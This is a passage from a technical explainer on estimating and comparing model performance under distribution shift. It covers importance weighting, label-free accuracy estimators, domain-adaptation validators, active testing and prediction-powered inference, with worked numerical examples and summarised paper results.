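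Flattening raises every weight to a power λ below 1, as in the toy regression. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 25 becomes 5. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), developers who flatten training weights still commonly choose λ by importance-weighted cross-validation, which uses the unflattened weights. The paper recommends combining models trained with different values of λ instead of choosing a single value.

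A *control variate* reduces the noise with almost no bias. The average weight should be 1, so if it comes out at 1.09 the validation set contains too many heavily weighted examples by luck, and the weighted score is probably off too. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) subtracts the part that this explains:

> V_β(f) = V_w(f) − β · (average weight − 1), with β = Cov(w·ℓ, w) / Var(w)

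Suppose the 1,000 validation examples happen to contain 120 hard cases instead of 100. Model A's weighted score is then 25%, the average weight is 1.09 and β is about 0.45. The correction subtracts 0.45 × 0.09, or 4 points, which returns the score to 21%. With only two kinds of case, the corrected score equals the simple average of the error rates on the two kinds. The correction cuts the standard error from 3.1 points to 2.5.

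The 2017 paper tested the correction on artificial data, in 100,000 simulated repetitions with 50 pool examples. Across all repetitions, it made almost no difference. In the 10% of repetitions with the most uneven weights, ordinary weighted cross-validation chose much worse settings, but the corrected version did not. On ozone measurements, where the pool came mostly from the start of the period, the corrected version was better throughout. Estimating β from the same data adds a small bias that shrinks like 1/K. The correction does not help in regions without pool data.

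### Weighting on a few chosen variables

If weighting on many variables fails, a developer can weight on only the few that matter most. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, do this for maps, where the choice between random and spatial splits is disputed. They describe each prediction by its environment and its distance to the nearest training point, and sort each variable into a few classes. They then choose weights so that the weighted share of validation examples in each class matches that class's share of the map, a method survey statisticians call *raking*. They also remove training points within a varying radius of each held-out point so that the validation set includes long distances.

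In simulations with 200 sampled places, only this combination and its classifier-weighted counterpart were nearly unbiased for random, clustered and environmentally lopsided samples alike. Ordinary leave-one-out was too optimistic for the clustered and lopsided samples. Holding out whole blocks tended to be too pessimistic, and matching distance alone corrected the bias only for the clustered samples. Matching more variables reduced the effective sample size. For the lopsided samples, it was 99% of the full number with distance alone, 40% with one environmental variable added, and 19% with four variables in fine classes.

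They then mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany from 503 monitoring stations, half of which stand in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies more in cities, so ordinary validation mostly measured performance where prediction is difficult. Weighting typically lowered the estimated error by 15% to 35% compared with the other methods. The effective sample size was only 63, because a few rural stations represented most of the country. The correction is plausibly in the right direction, but this is unconfirmed because nobody has measured the true error across the countryside.

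For images there is no short list of meaningful variables, but a trained network has already computed one. *Deep Embedded Validation*, which You, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, computes the weights from the network's features, the outputs of its later layers. The method suits networks trained on labelled pool images and unlabelled target images together, with a penalty that makes the two sets of features alike. For each candidate network, the developer

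1. runs the training, validation and target images through the network and keeps the features;
2. trains a small classifier to tell training features from target features;
3. converts its odds into a weight for each validation image;
4. averages the weighted validation losses, applies the control variate, and picks the candidate with the lowest result.

Training has brought the two sets of features closer together, so the weights are less extreme than they would be on raw images. The table gives the average target accuracy, in percent, of the network each method picked.

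| Selection method | VisDA (computer-made to real images) | Office-31 (photographs of office objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation on the pool | 66.4 | 82.6 |
| Weights from a fixed, pretrained network | 54.7 | 83.7 |
| Deep Embedded Validation | 72.4 | 87.8 |
| Oracle selection | 72.6 | 88.2 |

On VisDA, weighting in a fixed feature space did far worse than not weighting, which You and colleagues attribute to unstable weights caused by a large gap between the validation and test data. Deep Embedded Validation reached 70.2% without the control variate, so most of its gain came from the choice of features. The tests used one training method per data set and a modest grid of settings.

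You et al. describe the estimate as unbiased, but that requires covariate shift and overlap to hold for the features, which isn't guaranteed even if both hold for the images. Images with different labels can have the same features, and the proportions of those labels can then differ between the pool and the target. In the earlier census example, leaving out education turned a change in the inputs into a change in the labelling rule, and a network that discards information can do the same.

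Reweighting fails worst when the network aligns the two sets wrongly. Suppose training gives the target's cats the same features as the pool's dogs, and vice versa. The features then overlap perfectly, so the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart and every weight is close to 1. The weighted score nearly equals the ordinary validation score, which may be excellent even though the network mislabels nearly every target image.

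## What can unlabelled test inputs reveal about performance?

Importance weighting uses unlabelled target inputs to estimate performance, assuming covariate shift. Other methods use the model's confidence, its agreement with other models or the mix of classes it predicts, and each also needs an assumption that links the pool to the target.

### Identical inputs, different error rates

Suppose a model's only input is a screening test result, and it predicts "ill" for every patient who tests positive. The pool has 1,000 patients, half of them ill. Of the 500 ill patients, 450 test positive, and so do 100 of the 500 healthy ones. The model is wrong about 150 patients, an error rate of 15%. At a new clinic, 270 of 1,000 patients test positive, and nobody knows yet who is ill.

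The change could be label shift, where the illness is rarer but the test works as before. It could also be covariate shift, where each test result implies the same chance of illness as in the pool.

| Kind of shift | Ill patients among the 1,000 | Healthy patients who test positive | Ill patients who test negative | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 100 | 180 | 10 | 19% |
| Covariate shift | 302 | 49 | 81 | 13% |

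Both rows have the same pool and unlabelled inputs, so any estimate calculated from them is the same in both and must be wrong in at least one. Testing a million more patients would only confirm that 27% are positive. Without assumptions, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the test results alone don't constrain who is ill.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that the pool distribution and the target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift allow just one labelling rule for the target. Estimating target accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for the target.

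Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar limit for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels. Users may want the list to include the true label at least 90% of the time for every class separately, because the average can be good even when the classifier often fails on a rare class. The classifier lists a label when it fits the input well enough to meet that class's threshold.

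The proof compares two targets with the same inputs. A certain class fits badly in one region of inputs, A, and better in another, B. In the first target, the class occurs only in B, so a strict threshold is enough. In the second, every input in A also belongs to the class, so the threshold has to be looser. A rule that doesn't use target labels must return the same lists for both targets. To be safe in the second, it has to list the class for most inputs in A, where the label is useless if the first target is the real one. For example, if A holds 20% of the inputs and examples of the class in B make up another 5%, the rule has to list the class for at least 87.5% of A. The average list is then 0.175 labels longer than necessary in the first target. The result holds even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

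Han and colleagues also tested thresholds set separately for each class on pool labels. On corrupted photographs, this raised coverage of the worst class from 39% to 67%. For a model that recognises human actions, tested on data from a different sensor, coverage of the worst class stayed at about zero. The proof allows any kind of shift, so it does not rule out guarantees for a developer who can justify assuming covariate or label shift.

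### Label shift and the confusion matrix

If the developer has good reason to assume label shift, the unlabelled inputs are enough to work out the new class frequencies. The method uses the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the model predicts each class for examples of each true class. In the pool, the screening model predicts "ill" for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Under label shift these two rates stay the same at the new clinic. If q is the share of patients there who are ill, then

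> share predicted ill = 0.9 · q + 0.2 · (1 − q)

The model predicts "ill" for 27% of the new patients, which gives q = 0.1. The target error rate is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 19%, as in the table. With more classes, each predicted class gives one such equation, and the developer solves them together.

The estimate of q is more precise when the model separates the classes well. With 1,000 new patients, the 27% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Solving for q divides this error by the difference between the two rates, 0.7, so q has a standard error of about 2 points. If the model predicted "ill" for 50% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, the difference would be 0.1 and the standard error of q would be more than 14 points.

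The equation also partly checks the label-shift assumption, under which the share predicted ill must lie between 20% and 90%. If only 10% of the new patients tested positive, no value of q would fit, and the developer would know that something else had changed. Estimates from different models should also agree, apart from sampling error. Passing these checks proves little, however. If the real change is covariate shift, the equation still returns 10%, with no sign of error, although 30% of the patients are ill.

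### Matching chosen statistics

For tabular data, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid estimating the full importance weight. They look for weights that make the pool match the target on a chosen list of statistics:

1. Divide each feature, and the model's own prediction, into ten bins, and compute the share of target inputs in each bin.
2. Find the sets of weights for the pool examples that reproduce all of these shares.
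3. Of these, take the set closest to equal weights, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. Average the weighted losses of the pool examples to estimate the target risk.

If some weighting of the pool can match the target shares, there is exactly one solution. It gives example i a weight proportional to exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)), where Φ(xᵢ) records which bins the example falls in and ξ contains one adjustable number per bin. The method therefore fits only a few numbers per feature, however large the pool. Keeping the weights close to equal also stops a few examples from dominating the score. This is much like the raking that Brenning and Suesse used for maps, applied to every feature and to the model's output.

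Matching the average input in the weighted pool to the target's average is not enough. Suppose half of the target inputs are at −2 and half at +2, while the weighted pool has half at −1 and half at +1. Both averages are 0, but a model could be right on every example in the pool and wrong on every target input. Comparing the share of inputs in each bin would reveal the difference.

The method also assumes that one model can do well on both the weighted pool and the target. Like the importance weights in the previous section, its weights cannot correct for a changed labelling rule, so it gives an error rate of 13% at the new clinic under either kind of shift.

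Amoukou and colleagues created 292 shifts from three tabular data sets by splitting the data on one feature at a time, then grouped the shifts by how much the model's error changed. Their method's error estimates were off by an average of 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the group, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for weights from a classifier that separates pool inputs from target inputs. When they also changed the class frequencies, from 20% positive in the pool to 50% in the target, the estimates were off by 3.1 to 6.4 points for their method and 9.8 to 24.9 for the classifier weights. In the most severe group, the true error had risen by 27 to 34 points, so the classifier weights missed most of the increase.

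### Thresholded confidence

A classifier usually gives a probability for each class, and its *confidence* in a prediction is the highest of these. The obvious estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the target inputs. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, but networks calibrated on the pool rarely stay calibrated after a shift. Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence*, which needs less:

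1. Measure the model's accuracy and the confidence of each prediction on the pool validation set.
2. Choose the threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the accuracy.
3. Estimate target accuracy as the share of target inputs above the same threshold.

Suppose the model is 90% accurate on the pool and 90% of the validation examples have a confidence above 0.65. If 78% of target inputs are above 0.65, the estimated accuracy on the target is 78%. The examples above the threshold need not be the ones the model gets right, but the method assumes that the share above the threshold still equals the accuracy on the target. It usually worked best when the confidence score was negative entropy, which uses all the class probabilities, rather than the highest class probability.

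The table gives the average difference between estimated and true target accuracy, in percentage points. The disagreement method trains a network twice with different random seeds and estimates the error rate as the share of target inputs on which the two copies disagree.

| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
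| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, subtypes seen in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The last two rows come from a benchmark whose classes are broad groups of ImageNet categories. A new subtype is, for example, a dog breed that was missing from the training photographs but should still be labelled "dog". Thresholded confidence was the best method on this benchmark too, but its average error of 11 points is too large for most decisions.

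Garg and colleagues also analyse a toy problem with one reliable feature and one spurious feature. If only the spurious feature's link to the label becomes stronger or weaker, thresholded confidence estimates accuracy correctly, however large the change. If the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the target, so that the clearest examples are missing, the method overestimates accuracy. A developer with only unlabelled data cannot be sure which change has occurred.

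### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, start from the straight lines between pool and target accuracy that Miller and colleagues found. A developer who knew the line could read off a model's target accuracy from its validation score, but fitting it takes target labels. Baek and colleagues found that *agreement*, the share of inputs on which two networks predict the same label, often follows almost the same line, and agreement needs no labels. Their simplest method has four steps:

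1. Measure the accuracy of several networks on the pool validation set.
2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the validation inputs and on the target inputs.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a straight line that gives target agreement from pool agreement.
4. Use that line to convert each network's pool accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy.

On satellite images, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. Neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line well on the tissue images from several hospitals or on the wildlife photographs. A developer can therefore plot agreement first and distrust the method if the points are scattered. A refined version of the method also uses each network's own agreement with the others. The table gives its average error in percentage points.

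| Test data | Agreement (refined version) | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Re-collected ImageNet photographs | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife photographs | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue images | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The agreement and accuracy lines had matching slopes only for neural networks, not for other kinds of model such as random forests. The networks can also be checkpoints from a single training run. Estimates from such checkpoints were off by 2.2 points on re-collected small photographs and 3.6 points on re-collected ImageNet photographs, so the method can also track target accuracy during training.

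Baek and colleagues observed the link between agreement and accuracy on benchmarks, but they have no proof that it must hold. It cannot hold for every shift, because agreement does not depend on the labels and would stay the same if every cat and dog label flipped, as in the earlier example. Networks that all use the same spurious feature, such as a grassy background, can also agree while making the same mistakes.

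The simple method also cannot change a developer's ranking of the candidates, because a rising line gives a higher estimate to every network with a higher validation score. It is useful for selection as a check on whether that ranking is likely to hold on the target. Baek and colleagues recommend choosing by pool accuracy when the agreement points fall on a line.

### Confidence and spread over classes

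A network can be confident but wrong about most inputs, for example if it puts every image in the same class. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore combine confidence with *dispersity*, which is how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. They compared 12 scores and found the *nuclear norm* the most reliable. To compute it, the developer puts the predicted probabilities in a table with one row per image and one column per class, adds up the table's singular values (which measure how much it varies in each independent direction), and scales the total so that it cannot exceed 1.

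| Predictions | Score |
|---|---|
| Certain, half of the images in each class | 1.00 |
| Certain, 90% of the images in one class | 0.89 |
| Certain, all images in one class | 0.71 |
| 50% for each class on every image | 0.50 |

The second row shows that the score assumes an even spread of classes. If 90% of the target images are cats, a perfect network scores 0.89, while a network that wrongly labels many of them as dogs can score 1.00. Deng and colleagues found that the score held up under moderate class imbalance, but that scores of this kind can fail when the imbalance is severe. Label shift often produces such an imbalance. The developer could first estimate the target class frequencies from the confusion matrix to check whether an even spread is plausible.

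### Validators for domain adaptation

Developers most need a label-free score in *unsupervised domain adaptation*, where a network trains on labelled pool data and unlabelled target data. The results depend heavily on hyperparameters, and training can make the network worse on the target. A *validator* is a score that ranks checkpoints without target labels. Pool accuracy is the simplest validator, and Deep Embedded Validation is another.

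Researchers have often used target labels to choose models instead of estimating performance without them. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which had official code. In 30 of these, the code chose models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels. Six papers described a label-free or reweighting validation method, but the code for five of them used target labels.

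This made progress look larger than it was. On Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects, papers from 2021 reported an average lead of 20.3 points over an older method on the task with the largest gap. With all the methods tuned equally, the largest lead was 7.9 points. Differences between validators mattered more than differences between training methods. Deep Embedded Validation picked a network no better than guessing on all 11 tasks. Even when limited to networks with at least 98% of the unadapted network's pool accuracy, it made choices 5 to 29 points worse than oracle selection.

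The same team then ran a much larger test, reported in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022). They saved 1,000,000 checkpoints from ten training methods, with 100 hyperparameter settings per method, on 31 tasks. One of their new validators, ClassAMI, clusters the images by their features and measures how well the clusters match the network's predicted classes. The table shows which validator ranked the checkpoints best for each training method, excluding one task on handwritten digits.

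| Best validator | Number of training methods | Target accuracy of the chosen networks | Points below oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClassAMI | 3 | 66.4% to 68.6% | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Nuclear norm | 1 | 64.5% | 1.7 |
| Pool accuracy | 6 | 59.8% to 62.2% | 3.3 to 6.3 |

Pool accuracy gave the best results for most methods. But on 12 tasks that moved between photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, the checkpoints selected by pool accuracy for those six training methods were almost exactly as accurate as the network before adaptation. For example, one method could raise accuracy on photographs from 44.1% to 53.8% for a network trained on clip art, but selecting by pool accuracy left it at 44.1%. The unadapted network had the best pool score because it had trained only on the pool. Pool accuracy ranked most of the other checkpoints correctly, but this didn't help because only the top-ranked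 checkpoint is selected.

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, compared 15 validators. The best by average rank was V-measure, which compares clusters with predicted classes. Averaged over six training methods and 21 tasks, the networks it chose had 66.3% accuracy on the target, compared with 65.6% for pool accuracy, 69.9% for oracle selection and 63.5% for the unadapted network. The leading validators worked better on target images held out from adaptation than on those used for it, so unlabelled data also need a held-out split.

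The results were worse when the pool data were no longer available during adaptation. On Office-Home, V-measure still chose networks with 61.3% accuracy, compared with 56.5% without adaptation, but its rank correlation with target accuracy was only 0.09. Several other validators sometimes chose networks with less than 2% accuracy. When the network instead adapted to each small batch of test images as it arrived, oracle selection gained at most about three percentage points over the unadapted network's 57.0%, and most combinations of method and validator did worse than not adapting. Including the unadapted network among the candidates did not prevent this, because the validators did not choose it.

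### Good estimates that rank models wrongly

The earlier distinction between level and order errors applies to label-free scores too. Suppose three candidates have target accuracies of 80%, 79% and 78%.

| Candidate | True target accuracy | Estimator 1 | Estimator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| B | 79% | 69% | 79.5% |
| C | 78% | 68% | 79% |

Estimator 1 is 10 points too low for every model but ranks them correctly. Estimator 2 is off by only 1.2 points on average, but it ranks B first and the best model last. Thresholded confidence can also misrank candidates. Baek and colleagues found that it gives inaccurate estimates for networks that do badly on the target, which a developer needs to recognise and reject.

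Many published results also concern estimating one model's accuracy on many test sets, which Deng and colleagues distinguish from ranking many models on one test set. Baek and colleagues, for example, report a rank correlation of 0.995 between estimated and true accuracy for a single network on many corrupted versions of the same photographs. This shows that the method can tell hard test sets from easy ones, but not that it can find the best of several networks on one test set.

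Even a high correlation across many models can be misleading, because the developer uses only the top of the ranking. One validator in the 2022 benchmark used the entropy of each network's predictions to measure how certain they were. On one Office-Home task, its rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.85, but checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had about the same score. A version of the correlation that gave more weight to the checkpoints with the highest scores or accuracies was 0.25.

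Training can also raise the score without improving accuracy. A method called TENT adapts a network by making its predictions on the test inputs more certain. Ericsson and colleagues used certainty to choose between an unadapted network and versions of it that TENT had adapted to Office-Home images. The chosen networks had an average accuracy of 2.4%, compared with 57.0% for the unadapted network.

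## How far does a small labelled sample of the real test data go?

Unlabelled target inputs are not enough to determine how well a model does, because different labelling rules can fit the same inputs. But if a developer draws 200 examples at random from the target distribution and an expert labels them, the model's error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of R_T. This holds under covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or any mixture of them, because the estimate doesn't use the pool. The drawbacks are that labelling takes the expert's time and a small sample gives a noisy estimate.

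### Two hundred labels against a hundred thousand

An error rate p, measured on n random examples, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Model B from the earlier example gets 6.5% of the pool and 12.5% of the target wrong. With 200 target labels, the standard error on the 12.5% is √(0.125 × 0.875 / 200), or about 2.3 percentage points. The table's last column combines bias and standard error into a typical distance from the true target error (the square root of the average squared difference).

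| Validation data for Model B | Average score | Standard error (points) | Typical distance from 12.5% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pool examples | 6.5% | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| 100,000 pool examples | 6.5% | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| 50 target examples | 12.5% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 200 target examples | 12.5% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 800 target examples | 12.5% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In this example, about 30 target labels estimate the test score at least as accurately as any number of pool labels, because the variance p(1 − p)/n equals the squared bias of 6 points at n = 30. If the bias were 1 point, it would take about 1,100 target labels. A small target sample therefore helps most when the mismatch is large. The developer doesn't know the bias in advance but can estimate it from the difference between the pool and target scores. With 200 target labels, a bias of 6 points is about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

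The sample can also rank models that differ a lot in accuracy, but it is less reliable for models that are close. If the mistakes of Models A and B are unrelated within each kind of case, B scores better about 99% of the time with 200 target labels and about 89% of the time with 50. If two networks have target error rates of 11.5% and 12.5%, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of inputs, the first scores better on 200 labels only about two thirds of the time.

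### One sample, two jobs

If a developer uses the target sample to pick the best of many models, and then reports that model's score on the same sample, selection again makes the estimate too optimistic. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true error of 12.5% and make unrelated mistakes. On a sample of 200 examples, the lowest measured error will average about 8%. The reported error is then more than 4 points too low on average, even though the sample has no mismatch bias.

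Choosing the model on one half of the sample and scoring it on the other keeps the reported score unbiased. With 100 labels in each half, the standard error rises from 2.3 to 3.3 points.

With only 40 labels, neither half can do its job. Twenty labels pick B over A about 78% of the time, and twenty more measure its error with a standard error of 7.4 points. The developer then has to decide which job matters more:

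- If the ranking on the pool probably carries over, they can choose on pool data (reweighted or specially split, if possible) and keep every target label for the report.
- If the ranking is in doubt, they can use the pool to narrow the field to two or three finalists, let the target sample choose among them, and treat the winner's score as optimistic. With few finalists the optimism is small. For two equally good models and 200 labels, it is about 1.3 points.

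Another option is to choose a model on one half, score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Every label is then used for both choosing and scoring. However, the model chosen may differ between the two halves, so the average describes the selection procedure rather than one particular model.

### Choosing which examples to label

Random sampling spends most of its labels confirming that the model is right. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, instead spend them where the model is likely to be wrong. The developer starts with N unlabelled target inputs and a budget of n labels, and then:

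1. trains a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict the labels;
2. uses the surrogate's probabilities to compute the expected loss of the model under test on each input (for an error rate, this is the probability that the surrogate gives to all labels other than the model's answer);
3. draws the next input at random, with probability proportional to its expected loss, and has it labelled;
4. retrains the surrogate on the new label if computing time allows, and repeats until the budget runs out.

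The plain average loss over these examples is too high, because the procedure seeks out mistakes. The developer knows the probability of every draw, however, and can undo the bias exactly. The *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, which Farquhar and colleagues derived for active learning, weights the loss ℓ_m of the m-th labelled example by v_m:

> estimate = (1/n) · Σ v_m · ℓ_m
>
> v_m = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) · [1 / ((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1]

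q_m is the probability with which the procedure drew that example from the N − m + 1 inputs still unlabelled. If all of them were equally likely, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), the square bracket is zero and the weight is 1. An example that was more likely than that to be drawn gets a weight below 1. The factor (N − n)/(N − m) shrinks the corrections as the budget approaches N, and when every input is labelled, all the weights are 1. The weights are called "levelled" because their average is 1 at every position in the sequence. A simpler version by the same researchers gives early draws more weight than late ones and is noisier.

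Suppose there are five scans, A to E, and we can label only two. The surrogate estimates a 40% chance that the model is wrong on A, 20% on each of B and C, and 10% on each of D and E. These sum to 100%, so they are also the probabilities of drawing each scan first. The model is actually wrong only on A, so its error rate is 20%.

If A comes first, its weight is 1 + (3/4) × [1/(5 × 0.4) − 1] = 0.625. Whichever scan comes second has a loss of zero, so the estimate is 0.625/2, or about 31%. The table gives all the possibilities.

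| Scans drawn | Probability | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then any other | 40% | 50% | 31% |
| B or C, then A | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| D or E, then A | 9% | 50% | 28% |
| Two scans without A | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all draws | | 34% | 20% |

The weighted estimate averages exactly 20% and varies less than an estimate from two scans drawn at random, which would be 50% two fifths of the time and 0% otherwise. Its standard deviation is about 14 points, compared with about 24 for the random draw.

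Sampling by loss can save labels because, if the probabilities were exactly proportional to the true losses, a single label would give the exact answer. The true losses are unknown, so the gain depends on how well the surrogate predicts them. Kossen and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify small pictures. For the same precision, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on ten classes of photographs or clothing, and about half as many on a hundred classes of photographs. These test sets came from the same distribution as the training data. After a shift, the surrogate may predict the losses less well, which would reduce precision but not introduce bias.

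Choosing inputs to label by the model's own uncertainty, without a surrogate, did worse than random sampling for a standard network trained on only 250 clothing images. The errors that add most to the loss are those the model makes confidently. Its own uncertainty gives them almost no chance of selection, so they carry enormous weights when they are selected. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate in that test because its mistakes differed from the network's. An ensemble of networks also worked well, even without retraining on the new labels. Kossen and colleagues also gave every input a minimum probability of selection to keep the weights bounded.

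Labels chosen to evaluate one model are less useful for evaluating another. The weights remain valid for any fixed model, but a second model that is wrong only on scan D would get an estimate of 88% whenever D came first, and 113% if E came first and D second. The estimates would still average 20%. A developer who wants to compare several models should therefore draw examples on which any of them might fail, or sample at random.

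### When active learning has labelled the pool

The same weights can correct a validation score computed on inputs that active learning chose to label, as long as every input had some chance of selection. Many active-learning methods always take the highest-scoring input, so the others have no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking an input at random with a small probability and otherwise following the usual rule.

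Without that change, the correction can overshoot. In the earlier example, annotators labelled only the 1,000 most uncertain of 10,000 inputs, and the uncorrected estimate was 30% when the true error rate was 6.6%. The weighted estimate leaves out the other 9,000 inputs, on which the model is wrong 4% of the time. This removes 0.9 × 4% = 3.6 points from the true rate, so the weighted estimate is 3%.

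The weights can also be used in training. In linear regression this helped, and a line fitted to a few weighted points came close to the line that all the labels would have given. For neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues found that training with the weights gave similar or slightly worse results on test data, although the weighted estimate was unbiased and often less noisy. Their explanation is that two errors partly cancel. A flexible network's loss on its own training examples is too low because it has fitted them, while active learning makes the training loss too high because it collects hard examples. Weighting removes only the second error, so it no longer offsets the first.

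Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested the cancellation explanation with a type of network that starts out favouring simple functions and so overfits less. If the explanation were right, the weights should have helped these networks. They made essentially no difference on nine regression data sets, with 40 repeats each. Murray and colleagues propose instead that the weights add variance, which offsets the gain from lower bias. They also argue that errors from variance and bias add up and cannot cancel out. The test is less decisive than it looks, because it needs the bias from active learning to exceed the overfitting. Murray and colleagues state in the introduction that it did, but in the results that it was smaller on the data sets shown.

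Neither explanation applies to validation, where the model is already fixed and there is no overfitting left to cancel. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights for validation, but warn that they matter less when the unlabelled data differ from the target, because the bias from that shift will usually be larger than the bias the weights correct.

### Cheap labels, corrected by a few true ones

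A developer often has another way to label the target inputs, such as a large general-purpose model that is good but not reliable. Trusting its labels outright would build its mistakes into the score. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the cheap labels on everything and a few true labels to correct them. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, write the estimate as the ordinary one plus a correction:

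> estimate = L_n + ω · (P_N − P_n)

L_n is the model's average loss on the n examples with true labels. P_n is its average loss on the same examples measured against the cheap labels, and P_N is the same quantity over all N target inputs. ω sets how much to rely on the cheap labels.

Suppose an expert labels 200 of 10,000 target inputs, and the model is wrong on 14% of those 200. According to the cheap labels, it is wrong on 17% of the same 200 and on 15% of the whole set. The 200 examples therefore seem about 2 points harder than average, so with ω = 1 the estimate is 14% − 2 points = 12%. Only the difference between the two cheap-label error rates, P_n and P_N, enters the estimate, so if the cheap labels overstate the error rate by the same amount everywhere, the overstatement cancels.

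The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the true loss and the loss according to the cheap labels. With the best ω, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N). At a correlation of 0.8, the 200 labels give an estimate as precise as about 540 would alone, and the standard error falls from 2.3 points to 1.4. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 265. If the cheap labels are useless, the best ω is normally zero and the estimate uses only the 200 labels, so in large samples a bad predictor does not make the estimate less precise.

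Using the model under test to produce the automatic labels usually doesn't help. Zou and colleagues show that for squared error, a model's predictions have zero error when scored against themselves, so P_N and P_n are both zero and the correction vanishes. An error rate computed from the model's predicted classes has the same problem. For the AUC or the share of true cases caught, however, the model's own predicted probabilities can reduce the variance.

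### Joining the two methods

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, a paper from July 2026, combine cheap labels with the deliberate choice of examples. They keep the weights v_m but replace each loss with what the cheap labels fail to explain:

> estimate = (1/n) · Σ v_m · [ℓ_m − ω · (p_m − P_N)]

where p_m is the loss on example m according to the cheap labels. Setting ω = 0 gives ordinary active testing, and drawing examples at random gives prediction-powered inference. In the five-scan example, if the cheap labels also show a mistake only on A, the bracket equals 0.2 for every scan with ω = 1. Any two scans drawn at random then give exactly 20%. In general, the method samples each input in proportion to the expected size of its bracket, so it looks for examples on which the cheap labels mislead rather than for examples the model gets wrong.

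Ashouritaklimi and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with up to 500 labels on four tabular regression tasks and two sets of photographs with 100 and 200 classes. General-purpose pretrained models supplied the approximate labels. With ω at 0.5, or estimated along the way, the new method had a lower median squared error than random sampling and ordinary active testing on all six tasks. With ω = 1 it was no better than random sampling on the 200-class photographs, where the approximate labels were presumably less correlated with the true loss. They suggest 0.5 as the cautious choice because it helps whenever that correlation is above about 0.25, while ω = 1 helps only above about 0.5.

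In the one other exception, a rival method that fills in the missing losses from its surrogate was sometimes more accurate when there were very few labels. This method is biased, and more labels don't necessarily remove the bias.

On both sets of photographs, ordinary active testing did worse than random sampling, which qualifies the 2021 results. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues attribute the failure to a surrogate that tracked the losses poorly, so the weights added more noise than the choice of examples removed. A developer cannot easily tell in advance whether a surrogate is good enough. A poor surrogate harms Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' method less because the cheap labels already account for part of the loss. In the four tasks the paper shows, the method's confidence intervals reached their intended 90% coverage at least as quickly as those of the other methods.

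All these estimators target the average loss over the N unlabelled inputs at hand, which are only a sample from the target distribution. With N = 1,000 and an error rate of 12.5%, the estimate of R_T would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point even if every label were known. The inputs must also be representative of the data the model will be used on. With ten thousand scans from one month, for example, we can estimate the error only for that month.

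### True labels from a different distribution

So far the true labels have come from the same distribution as the cheaply labelled inputs. Often a developer has true labels for the annotated pool and only cheap ones for the target. Zou and colleagues extend prediction-powered inference to this case by weighting each labelled example. Let π(x) be the probability that an input x has a true label when both data sets are put together. The developer can aim at one of three quantities:

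| Population of interest | Weight on each labelled example |
|---|---|
| Labelled and unlabelled data together | 1/π(x) |
| Unlabelled data only | (1 − π(x))/π(x) |
| Labelled data only | 1 |

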